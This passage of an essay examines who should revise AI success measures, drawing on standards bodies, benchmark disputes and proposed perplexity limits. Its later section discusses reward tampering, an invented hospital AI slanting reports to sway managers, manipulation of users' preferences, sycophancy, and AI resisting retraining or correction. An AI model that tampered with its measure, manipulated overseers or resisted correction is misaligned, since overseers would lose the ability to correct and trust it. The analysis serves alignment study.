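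The Boskin episode partly supports the objection that unelected experts would end up deciding values. Suppose a scorer for a medical chatbot has counted every refusal as safe, and now proposes to count refusals of harmless questions as failures. The scorer might call the new method more accurate, but it would also reward chatbots that answer more readily. That would help patients who can't reach a doctor and endanger some who misunderstand the advice. Statisticians have no special standing to weigh one group's interests against the other's.

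The scorer could be required to rescore saved answers under a new method before adopting it, and to publish who would gain and who would lose. If the new method changed which models passed, or substantially affected any group of users, the people responsible for the aim would have to approve it, even if the scorer called the change technical. Britain's Chancellor had a similar power over the Retail Prices Index, but only on behalf of certain bondholders. The scorer should compare each new method with the last version they approved, not just the previous one. Otherwise it could change the definition of safety without approval through a series of small revisions, each below the threshold.

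## What do standards bodies suggest?

A public office that scored AI systems would need an agreed standard to score them against. Standards bodies write and regularly revise these standards, although many of the drafters work for companies that will have to comply. Standards bodies have good ways of keeping old results meaningful after a revision, but they have less protection against whoever funds their work or can overrule it.

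### How ISO and IEC revise a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a set of basic procedures. Each has one member per country, usually a national standards body such as Britain's BSI. Expert committees draft the standards, and a country that commits to working on a committee becomes a participating member, or P-member. ISO (2020) describes the main stages in a handbook for committee members:

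1. Somebody proposes the work. A new standard needs a vote, but a committee can usually decide for itself to revise an existing one.
2. The committee circulates drafts until its members reach consensus on the technical content.
3. Every national member then has twelve weeks to comment and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.
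4. ISO publishes the standard, unless the committee's leaders want another vote on the final text.

The quarter rule gives some power to countries that did none of the drafting. If 60 countries voted and all 30 P-members approved, 16 votes against from the other 30 would still stop the draft. ISO doesn't count abstentions, so if 20 of the other 30 abstained, the remaining 10 could not stop it even if they all voted against it.

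At least every five years, ISO also asks its members whether to confirm, revise or withdraw each standard. The ISO/IEC (2026) directives provide for "stability dates", which tell users how long a text should stay unchanged. A scheduled review makes it harder to keep a bad measure by never discussing it, as Argentina's economy minister did when he postponed the new price index without setting a date.

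Helping to write ISO standards is expensive. Experts' employers usually pay for their time and travel, while ISO is funded mainly by membership fees and sales of standards. ISO expects national members to show drafts to the widest possible range of people before voting. But unlike a company that sells hospital software, a patients' group probably can't pay someone to attend meetings for three years. ISO tries to reduce a similar imbalance between countries by pairing members from richer and poorer ones.

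### Rough consensus on the internet

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical rules, has no members. Anyone may join its discussions, online or in person, and its procedures treat participants as individuals, not as representatives of organisations. It holds no formal votes. An introduction edited by ten Oever and Moriarty quotes the computer scientist David Clark's summary: "We believe in rough consensus and running code."

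Consensus is "rough" when the working group has understood and properly considered every technical objection, even if some people still disagree. The chair decides whether the group has done this. So one engineer should be able to stop a design by showing that it will fail, and a company shouldn't be able to win just by sending a hundred people.

Someone who thinks the chair made the wrong decision can appeal to the responsible area director, then to two higher bodies. BTW Media's *RFC 2026 and the rights of an objector* gives two grounds for objecting: the group didn't adequately consider the person's views, or its technical choice seriously endangers the work. Each appeal must come within two months of the decision. An appeal guarantees a review, but not the remedy the objector wants. IETF AIPREF Working Group's *An Unofficial Guide to Participating in the IETF* warns that an appeal based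 only on having been in the minority is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

This would work well for many changes to an AI measure's method, because an outsider with a better argument could overrule the developer's staff. It would work much less well for changes to the measure's aim. A patient who says that waiting in an ambulance matters as much as waiting indoors hasn't found a technical fault, so a chair would have no neutral way to judge whether the group had answered her.

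Open participation also costs money. Meeting fees, sponsors and the non-profit Internet Society fund the IETF's administration, but participants or their employers pay for the work itself. Companies with many engineers can follow every discussion, even though they have no extra votes.

### What an edition number does

Auditors can certify that a company's information security management meets a standard called ISO/IEC 27001, and the certificate names the edition they used. When the 2022 edition replaced the 2013 one, companies had three years to switch. A certificate from 2019 no longer shows that a company meets the current standard, but it still shows what the auditor checked. Publishing an easier edition would not turn a failed audit from 2019 into a pass.

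The IETF never changes a numbered standard after publication. A revision gets a new number, and the old document stays available but is marked obsolete in the index.

A contract that cites "ISO/IEC 27001:2013" fixes the text, while one that cites "ISO/IEC 27001" normally means the latest edition. A hospital might want an undated reference for security, so that its vendor has to keep up with new editions, and a dated one for the score that decides the vendor's fee. A developer that claims its model complies with a specification document should likewise give the document's date. Settling a prediction under the old version is easy once everyone can find that version and knows which one applied.

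### The redefinition of the kilogram

Edition numbers preserve what an old result meant, but they don't make old and new results comparable. The people who redefined the kilogram in 2019 had to preserve the meaning of old measurements and keep them comparable with new ones, because nobody could replace every weight in the world.

Until 20 May 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder kept near Paris. Over a century, some of its official copies had drifted from it by about 50 micrograms (millionths of a gram). Because the cylinder's mass was one kilogram by definition, if it lost mass, the official mass of everything else increased.

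The new definition fixes the value of the Planck constant, $h$, a constant of nature that links energy to frequency. BIPM, the international bureau that looks after units of measurement, gives it as exactly

$$h = 6.62607015 \times 10^{-34}\ \text{J s}.$$

Scientists kept the new kilogram consistent with the old one by measuring $h$ in terms of the old kilogram before fixing the value of $h$. One kind of experiment balanced a weight against an electromagnetic force, and another counted the atoms in a silicon sphere. Scientists required the results to agree closely, then made the best combined value exact. The change moved an uncertainty of about one part in a hundred million from $h$ to the cylinder's mass, which had previously been exact. For the cylinder, that uncertainty is about ten micrograms. Member states approved the redefinition unanimously in November 2018.

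The experiments still didn't agree well enough for each country to rely on its own. *Report from the CCM Task Group on the Phases for the Dissemination* (Davidson, 2023) describes a three-phase transition. National laboratories kept using the cylinder until February 2021, with extra uncertainty added. They then switched to a shared "consensus value", which they will keep until their experiments agree.

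BIPM calculated the first consensus value from three estimates of the kilogram, which differed from the old scale by 0, +12.4 and −18.8 micrograms:

$$\frac{0 + 12.4 - 18.8}{3} \approx -2.1.$$

This simple average gives no extra weight to the third estimate, which was the most precise. Weighting each estimate by the inverse square of its uncertainty would have given about −7.3. Counting the old cylinder equally kept the first adjustment small. According to BIPM (2023), the second consensus value put the cylinder at 7 micrograms below a kilogram, with an uncertainty of 20 micrograms. Laboratories that had already made the first adjustment therefore had to adjust by another 5 micrograms, but the accuracy they advertise to customers did not have to change.

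An AI developer could copy much of this process. It could run the old and new tests on the same saved models, publish the largest difference it will accept, and switch only once the results agree within that limit. But the people responsible for the kilogram all wanted to measure the same thing, and the old measurements were nearly right. For the health software that used cost in place of illness, the new measure was useful because it ranked patients differently, so requiring continuity with the old results would have been a mistake. If a supposedly technical revision fails a continuity test, there is reason to ask whether it changes the aim.

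### The accounting rule of October 2008

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the rules that companies in much of the world use to calculate their profits. It normally publishes a draft and invites comments before changing a rule, but it skipped this step in October 2008.

Under the rules at the time, banks had to value many of their investments at current market prices. When prices collapsed after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, the banks had to report the losses at once. American rules let banks move some assets out of the market-price category in rare circumstances, and European banks complained that they could not do the same. On 7 October the EU's finance ministers called for equal treatment. The European Commission was ready to change the rule in EU law if the IASB didn't act.

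The IASB's trustees let it suspend its usual procedure, and on 13 October it issued the amendment. The amendment let banks move certain assets into categories that did not require them to report each fall in price as a loss. Banks that did so before 1 November could use the prices of 1 July, before the worst falls. The Commission wrote the change into EU law two days later.

Deutsche Bank reported a pre-tax profit of €93 million for the third quarter. Without the reclassification, which added €845 million, it would have reported a loss of about €750 million. The bank had not sold anything or recovered any money. As with Oklahoma's pass marks, people could choose a definition after seeing the results.

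Outsiders know the effect at Deutsche Bank because the amendment required banks to disclose the gains or losses they would have reported under the old definition. But the accounting researchers Jannis Bischof, Ulf Brüggemann and Holger Daske found that about two-thirds of the banks that reclassified assets did not fully comply with the disclosure rules.

Since 2009, the trustees of the IASB's parent foundation have answered to a monitoring board of public authorities. The foundation also changed its rules so that three-quarters of the trustees can approve a very short consultation on urgent amendments, but can't eliminate it. A later standard, IFRS 9, lets companies reclassify financial assets only if they change how they manage those assets, and doesn't let them backdate the reclassification.

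These are sensible reforms, but the pressure came from a government that could rewrite the standard, and the EU still decides which accounting standards become EU law. Its ministers had a fair claim to act, since they answer to voters, unlike the IASB, and a banking collapse would have hurt millions of people. But they could have openly relaxed the capital requirements for banks and left the measure of profit alone. Investors would then have seen both the losses and the decision to tolerate them.

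### How AI benchmark keepers make revisions

MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computers train and run AI models, has the closest equivalent in AI to an edition number. MLCommons, a consortium whose members include companies whose chips the tests compare, runs it in numbered rounds, with the rules settled before companies submit results. Submitters check one another's entries before publication, and anyone who cites a result has to name the version. Because the submitters are competitors, they have a strong incentive to find each other's mistakes, but they have less reason to object to a rule that suits them all.

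Arena, the leaderboard on which people vote between two models' answers, is less formal. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025), accused its operators of letting a few large companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Invented numbers show why this could matter. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a random error of 8 points (one standard deviation), the best will on average score about

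$$2.0 \times 8 = 16$$

points too high. The researchers also found that large companies' models appeared in far more comparisons, which gave those companies more data for training, and that Arena had removed many models without announcing it.

Arena's operators replied that the paper contained errors, that they had disclosed private testing and that any developer could use such testing. They also argued that a model's public score comes from new votes after its release, so a lucky private result soon stops mattering. This is a good answer to the calculation above, but it doesn't address the worry that a company can use many trials to find the version voters like most, which may not be the most useful one. Arena has since begun selling evaluations to developers whose models it ranks.

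OpenAI, an AI developer, helped create the measure SWE-bench Verified and later abandoned it. Researchers at Princeton had built a test in which models fix real software faults. In 2024 OpenAI worked with them to publish 500 problems that human programmers had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this set and advised others to do the same. It had audited 138 problems that its models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that could reject correct solutions. Leading models could also reproduce some of the original solutions from memory.

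Those are strong reasons to retire a benchmark. But OpenAI audited problems that its models often failed, so it was more likely to find tests that were too strict than too easy. It also could not withdraw the benchmark for everyone, and other developers could keep quoting their scores. Without a body entitled to retire the measure, each company could choose when to stop using it.

### Standards for the EU AI Act

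The European Union has given standards bodies a much larger role. Its AI Act sets broad requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, for high-risk systems and leaves much of the detail to European standards. Once the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these texts. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. That October they decided to speed up several late drafts by giving them to small drafting groups and allowing publication without a final vote if the earlier vote was positive. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August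 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Shortening the procedure was less drastic than what the IASB did, because national members could still comment and vote once. But small groups make it easier for a few companies to shape the text. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found that over half the members of the responsible committee worked for companies or consultancies. These members have expertise the committee needs, but deciding how much error is acceptable in a system that screens job applicants is also a choice about how to treat people. A public body still makes the final decision, because the Commission can refuse to list a standard or can write its own specifications instead.

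### Perplexity as a shared limit

In late 2026, leading AI companies began to discuss a measure that could restrict all of them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and suggested perplexity as the measure. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

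A language model reads text in chunks called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. For a text of $N$ tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

and perplexity is $e^L$. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Lower figures mean better predictions. OpenAI measures its models on its own internal source code, where GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*.

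The formula is less objective than it looks because its result depends on how a developer divides the text. Suppose a model's logarithms for one document add up to 900. A developer who splits the document into 1,000 tokens gets a loss of 0.90, while one who splits it into 900 tokens, with the same total, gets 1.00. If developers had to stop when the loss fell below 0.95, the first would have to stop and the second could continue. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this particular problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in how the company splits text, but still considers the measure highly useful.

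Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. This is a later stage of training, in which models learn from rewards, and loss doesn't measure its effects. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

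| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Developers under such a limit would also want their models to look worse at predicting text than they are, so they might test them on an unfamiliar document. Kaplan would rather combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results.

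Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against using loss alone. But his alternative would need revision more often, because capability tests become less useful over time, as SWE-bench Verified did. Each replacement test could also change the limit.

Neither company has settled who could make those revisions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's post doesn't set the first limit or name anyone to check compliance. Kaplan says developers could adopt Pachocki's idea individually. Each could then also revise its own measure, which would repeat the weakness of their voluntary safety policies.

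A joint committee of developers would be only slightly better. If five companies all had to agree, the one closest to the limit could veto any correction that tightened it. If a majority were enough, four companies that had fallen behind could tighten the limit to hold back the leader. All five might also agree to loosen it.

A technical body open to outsiders could reasonably decide how to correct for token size. It would need a shared test text that developers couldn't train on. Adding the effects of reinforcement learning would be a different kind of revision, because it would change which abilities the limit is meant to restrain. OpenAI says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. If so, companies aren't entitled to revise the measure on their own, because a new measure can raise the limit even if the number stays the same.

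## Should the AI system have a say?

Companies that help set a limit on their own models have a reason to prefer a loose one. An AI system that can influence its own success measure may have a similar reason, even if nobody meant to give it one. How the system would use that influence depends on which version of the measure it uses to evaluate its plans.

Suppose the scheduling software at the invented hospital is a capable AI agent that also writes the monthly reports the hospital's managers read. The managers are deciding whether to start the four-hour clock at the nurse's assessment. If they do, the software will leave more patients in ambulances, because the wait before the assessment will no longer count.

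| | Score by the measure in force next year | Score by the present measure |
|---|---|---|
| Managers keep the present measure | 84 | 84 |
| Managers start the clock at the nurse's assessment | 93 | 78 |

If the software maximises its score under whatever measure applies next year, the change raises its score by nine points, so its best plan is to write reports that make the change look attractive. If it judges every plan by the present measure, the change would lower its score by six points, so its best plan is to write reports that persuade the managers to keep that measure.

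Judging by the present measure happens to protect the patients in ambulances here, but the software would resist a better measure just as much. For example, putting the sickest patients first would also lower the four-hour score.

### Judging plans by the present measure

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "reward tampering" for a system's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. The software would be tampering if it slanted a report so that the managers adopted an easier measure, but not if it only exploited the existing bad measure by having the sprained wrist treated before the sicker patient.

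A simple computer game illustrates the problem. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, but the agent's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the rewards by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent, which maximises whatever reward it will receive, does best by making both rocks and diamonds valuable and collecting them all.

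One remedy, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed, is to make the agent judge future outcomes by the reward function it has now. If $R_k$ is the reward function at time $k$ and $S_t$ is the state of the world at a later time $t$, the agent maximises

$$\sum_{t>k} R_k(S_t) \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R_t(S_t).$$

Changing the reward function no longer raises the total directly, but it can still change what the agent does later. An agent that takes this into account will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks, because after a correction it would stop collecting them. An agent that plans as if it will always follow its current reward function has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles. In the game, it ends up collecting diamonds.

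Hospital software built in this second way would forecast a four-hour score of 84 whatever the managers decided, because it would wrongly assume it would keep scheduling as before. It would therefore have nothing to gain from slanting its reports. But it also wouldn't prepare for a change it could see coming, or protect its measure from an accidental one.

The result also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does, which is rarely true of a public success measure. When a hospital changes a published target, doctors and ambulance crews change their behaviour too, so the software could still have a reason to influence the choice of target.

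Designers could instead have the agent learn what the user wants and treat corrections as evidence. In the game, such an agent goes straight to the user. But it may dismiss a correction it judges uninformative, and it will judge badly if its designers gave it wrong assumptions about how people express their wishes. It could also have a reason to press people for information in ways they dislike.

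Protecting the reward function doesn't protect the data that go into it. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving. The hospital's software could do something similar by logging a painkiller as treatment. The people who revise the measure therefore also need records that the system can't alter.

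### Making the system indifferent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI with explosives attached and a person ready to set them off if it misbehaves. A sufficiently clever AI would take control of the detonator first. Armstrong proposes adjusting its utility function, the scale on which it ranks outcomes, so that it expects the same value whether or not the explosives go off. The AI then has no reason to take control of the detonator.

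For a revision, the same idea means adding a compensating term to the new score:

$$C = E[\text{old score} \mid \text{no revision}] - E[\text{new score} \mid \text{revision}].$$

At the hospital, $C = 84 - 93 = -9$. The software's expected total would be 84 whether the managers kept the present measure or changed it, since $93 - 9 = 84$. If they were considering a harder measure on which it would score only 70, $C$ would be $+14$. Once the managers have made the change, $C$ is a constant, so the software does best by following the new measure. The main attraction of this adjustment is that designers can make it without fully understanding the original utility function.

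Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate the compensating term with a robot at a concert. The robot's job is to give wristbands to guests old enough to drink, then sell drinks to anyone wearing one. It loses a point if it asks for identification or if a human catches a mistake at the door, but humans check only 1% of guests. Giving everyone a wristband earns the robot an average of 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to guests who look old enough. With a compensating term at the switch from door to bar, future drink sales no longer affect how it hands out wristbands.

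The robot then relies on appearance, which is right only two-thirds of the time. Compensation stopped the second reward from distorting the first job, but the reward for doing that job remained weak.

Indifference can also give a system an incentive to cause its own shutdown or revision. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points. The agent has a shutdown button, and if the button is pressed, the agent receives the score it would expect in cases where the button isn't pressed. Suppose it can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 points however the coin lands, and it builds the arm. Hospital software with the same flaw could provoke a review of its measure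 whenever its monthly score was low.

The note *indifference utility functions* instead sets the compensation by comparing two cases in which someone has pressed the button, one where the change goes through and a rare one where it fails. In the coin example, tails would then be worth nothing even after the arm had pressed the button. The agent would expect 5 points with or without the arm, so it would have no reason to build it.

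### Keeping revision possible

An indifferent system has no incentive to interfere with a revision, but also none to keep revision possible. Suppose the managers can revise the measure only if the software keeps a log, and keeping it takes enough staff time to lower the four-hour score from 84 to 83.9. The software's expected score is 83.9 with the log and 84 without it, whether or not a revision comes, because $C$ makes up for any loss under the new measure. It will therefore stop keeping the log.

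Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent with this kind of compensation won't give up anything, however small, to make sure that it can shut down properly. For example, if it were writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site, it wouldn't make the slightest effort to ensure that the machines stopped when someone pressed the shutdown button.

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it. Such a system tolerates or assists changes to itself and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and creates new systems only if people can correct those too. None of the utility functions examined in the paper met all of its requirements. Penalizing deception is a poor substitute, because the system still has a reason to look for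 deception that the penalty doesn't cover.

Later work has solved only parts of the problem. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) discuss a version called causal indifference, which gives an agent a reason to prepare for any instruction it might receive but no reason to keep people properly informed. They found no algorithm that made systems accept correction in all the plausible test cases.

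They also define a standard based on behaviour instead of motives. The system must shut down when someone tells it to, make sure the person asks for a shutdown whenever one is needed, and remain safe to switch off. The last condition stops it from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. The standard still permits some manipulation. For example, a system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and they might still be better off on balance.

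The hospital could adapt this standard to revisions. The software would have to accept a new measure, warn the managers when the current one was failing, and leave staff able to run the emergency department without the software during a change.

These results concern idealised agents with an explicit utility function, and nobody can extract such a function from a large language model or add a term to it. The results are more useful for deciding which incentives developers should test for than for predicting what AI systems will do. Some experiments also suggest that AI models may resist retraining.

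### Changing the people who choose the measure

A system can influence a revision without touching the measure at all, by changing what the people in charge of it want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first Bob would rate this at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates more of the same at +100 each time. Over three steps the total is

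$$-100 + 100 + 100 = 100.$$

A system that maximises Bob's rating at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Using Bob's original preferences throughout would prevent this, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one even if he began to change his mind. Asking him again from time to time might not help, because by then he might sincerely want to remain a conspiracy theorist.

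Making the system plan less far ahead is only a partial solution. It rules out slow forms of influence, but clickbait works immediately, and a system with a short planning horizon won't account for clickbait later reducing users' trust.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, including the person's final view and the views they would have developed without the system. Each can either reward undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. Their strictest rule allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this rule is to do nothing.

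The numbers would be the same if the system were offering Bob piano lessons, which he hated at first and later loved, and most people would welcome that influence. Designers can't tell from the mathematics alone which influence is legitimate, so somebody has to make that judgement.

At the hospital, managers who have spent two years reading reports organised around the four-hour score may come to believe that waiting times matter most. They might then sincerely reject a better measure. Neither a voting rule nor a duty to disclose would catch this, because nobody would be hiding anything. The hospital could get some protection by also asking people who had never read the reports, such as patients or doctors elsewhere.

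Recent evidence suggests that AI models can affect how people judge them. In a 2026 *Science* study by Stanford researchers, described in Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, participants judged sycophantic answers more trustworthy and said they were more likely to return to the AI that gave them. Similarly, people who tried the flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 seemed to like it. If a developer uses customers' opinions to revise its success measure, flattery can raise a model's score now and also make the next measure more favourable to flattery. The Stanford study doesn't show that any model flatters people in order to change its measure, but flattery can have this effect without that intent.

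### Advice without a vote

A system that could gain from a revision shouldn't be able to approve it, for much the same reason that Hanson would not let markets approve changes to how welfare is measured. The system could still give advice. A model that has handled thousands of awkward requests may be good at finding conflicting instructions, and people can check what it finds.

Anthropic already consults Claude on its constitution. Askell and colleagues report that several Claude models commented on drafts, and in many cases wrote first drafts of text for the human authors. Anthropic asks its current models for feedback and hopes to develop more formal ways of doing so. It has also committed to interviewing models when it retires them and recording any preferences they have about future models.

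Letting the models write first drafts gives them part of the power to propose changes, which goes further than letting them advise. Editors can reject anything in a draft but may not notice what is missing from it.

It is difficult to tell what difference the consultation made. The acknowledgements call the models "valuable contributors and colleagues" but don't identify any passage that changed because a model objected to it. Anthropic says that disagreement from Claude could lead it to change its approach, though it would weigh this against other considerations, including its commercial strategy. If Anthropic published the models' comments with its replies, outsiders could see which it had acted on and which it had overridden.

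The models' approval is much less informative than their objections. A guide to Askell and colleagues' constitution summarises a test from an Anthropic system card, a report the company publishes about its models. Anthropic gave four Claude models the full constitution and asked each 25 times whether it endorsed the text, what it would change and which provision was weakest. Claude Mythos Preview began with "yes" all 25 times.

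Claude's endorsement of its constitution is less impressive than an independent reader's would be, because Anthropic uses the constitution to train Claude. Researchers at Anthropic have also experimented with training models on documents that discuss who Claude is. A model trained on a worse constitution might endorse it just as readily.

Anthropic also wants Claude's agreement because it thinks imposed values are brittle, and that values a model understands and endorses are more likely to hold under pressure. This may be true, but it makes agreement a goal of the training, so Claude's agreement isn't evidence that the constitution is right. A fairer test would put the same questions to a model that had never been trained on the constitution, and would also show Claude altered versions to see whether it endorsed those too.

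### Could the system have interests of its own?

There is a moral argument for giving the system more than an advisory role. Askell and colleagues consider Claude's moral status deeply uncertain, but that uncertainty doesn't justify ignoring any interests Claude has. If Claude can be harmed, retraining it to a new measure might harm it, and people normally expect a say in decisions that could change who they are. Claude's constitution acknowledges that Claude lacks an employee's rights and freedoms and hasn't consented to its role the way an employee does. Anthropic also earns money from Claude, which gives the company a reason to underestimate Claude's interests.

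Having an interest in a decision doesn't give anyone the right to make it alone. The hospital's patients have a far more certain interest in the four-hour score than the software does, and they don't set it by themselves. Giving a model a vote would also give more power to its developer, which could train the next model to support whatever revision the developer wanted. Training shapes what a model says about its interests, so those statements are hard to interpret.

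It would be safer to have someone outside the company assess how a revision might affect the model, and to require the developer to publish that assessment before making the revision. Developers can also make retraining easier to undo. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the stored numbers that determine how a model behaves) of every model it deploys, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them. If Anthropic later concluded that a revision had wronged a model, it could at least restore the earlier version.

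## Should users, the public or the state decide?

If an AI system may advise on its success measure but not approve changes to it, people must approve them. At present, the developer's staff do so. Users depend on the system, the public lives with its effects, and the state can make rules that every developer must follow, so each has a claim to part of the developer's power.

### What developers owe their users

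A user who has spent a year setting up an AI assistant may suddenly find that it behaves differently. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers owe such users fiduciary duties, like those a trustee owes to the people whose money she manages.

On Lange's account, these duties arise when one party undertakes, openly or by implication, to act in another's interest and the other reasonably relies on it. Power alone doesn't create them, since an employer has a lot of power over employees without being their trustee. A developer gives this undertaking through design when it builds an assistant for advice or companionship that presents itself as acting for the user and invites her to depend on it. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't necessarily cancel the undertaking. The user also can't protect herself, because she can't inspect the training or the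 plans for revision.

A single question to a chatbot probably creates no such relationship. Lange looks at what the developer built the system for, how much personal information it invites and how long people are meant to use it. A general-purpose assistant would qualify if someone had used it for months, given it custom instructions and trusted it with personal details.

Two of the duties apply most directly to revision. Candour requires the developer to announce important changes in advance, give reasons that users can understand, and allow a reasonable transition period. Lange cites a study of an AI companion whose developer changed its behaviour without telling users. Afterwards, the share of posts about mental health in its user community rose roughly fivefold.

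Good faith limits the grounds on which a developer may revise the success measure. Suppose a developer decides that people would be better off with an assistant that resists their requests more often. It announces and explains the change, and expects to lose business. Lange still counts this as a breach, because people signed up for an assistant and not for the developer's idea of how they should use one. A trustee who invested competently but chose investments to suit her own ideology would commit a similar breach. Developers may design new products as they like, but they need a stronger justification for imposing a new design on existing users, and should offer a setting that keeps the old behaviour where they can.

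This is a good argument for telling users about revisions and respecting their settings, but a weaker one for letting them choose the measure for everybody.

### When users disagree, or like the harm

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users protested so strongly that the company restored the old model for paying customers. Offering a choice of models can settle a disagreement like this one, but the invented hospital can't give each patient a separate queue. If its software starts putting the sickest first, the patient with the sprained wrist has to wait longer. Lange leaves conflicts between users to later work. Trust law requires a trustee to treat several beneficiaries even-handedly, but that rule wouldn't determine how to weigh one patient's pain against another's delay.

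The people with the most at stake may not be users. Managers and doctors use the hospital's software, but the patients never chose it. Lange allows a developer to revise a system to protect third parties, but the duties Lange describes are owed only to users, and the argument covers only people who use a system voluntarily.

Lange's limit on revision has exceptions for complying with the law, preventing abuse and protecting children or third parties. A developer that gives a safety reason must actually be acting on it, and must still disclose the change.

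Flattery is a harder test. Lange holds that a developer breaches its duties to users by training a model to flatter them, so removing the flattery gives them what they were already owed. But Lange also thinks the developer would breach its duties if it made the model disagree more often because it believed disagreement was good for people. The two changes might look the same to an outsider, and users who enjoyed the flattery would probably oppose both. Because only the developer's reasons differ, Lange wants developers to record them for later review.

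Advance notice can also do harm. If OpenAI had given users a month's notice before reversing the flattering GPT-4o update, they would have had the flattering model for another month. The notice period should therefore not apply when a developer restores an earlier version.

### Asking the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the principle that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone, which is the main argument for involving the public. A model's default answers on politics or religion can influence people who never use it and who have no contract with the developer or account to cancel.

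Anthropic tried public drafting in 2023, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers removed duplicates, combined similar ideas and trained a small model on the resulting constitution. About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. In tests, the model trained on the public constitution was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias.

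This was encouraging evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules. But the participants could only propose rules, and Anthropic decided which ones to use in its products. It kept its own constitution and later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the version used for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI's August 2025 survey asked people to judge answers instead of writing rules. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and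 criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. If it measures how often people and the model preferred the same answer in a pair, random rankings would produce 50% agreement. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. The model may therefore have agreed with people partly because it had learned what they like, regardless of what the Spec required.

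OpenAI drafted amendments from the disagreements, partly with an automated process and partly by having a researcher read the participants' reasons. Staff then reviewed the drafts. According to a summary by LLMBase, OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Despite substantial support for allowing more political content tailored to particular people, it declined because of the risk of large-scale targeted manipulation. It also deferred a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults.

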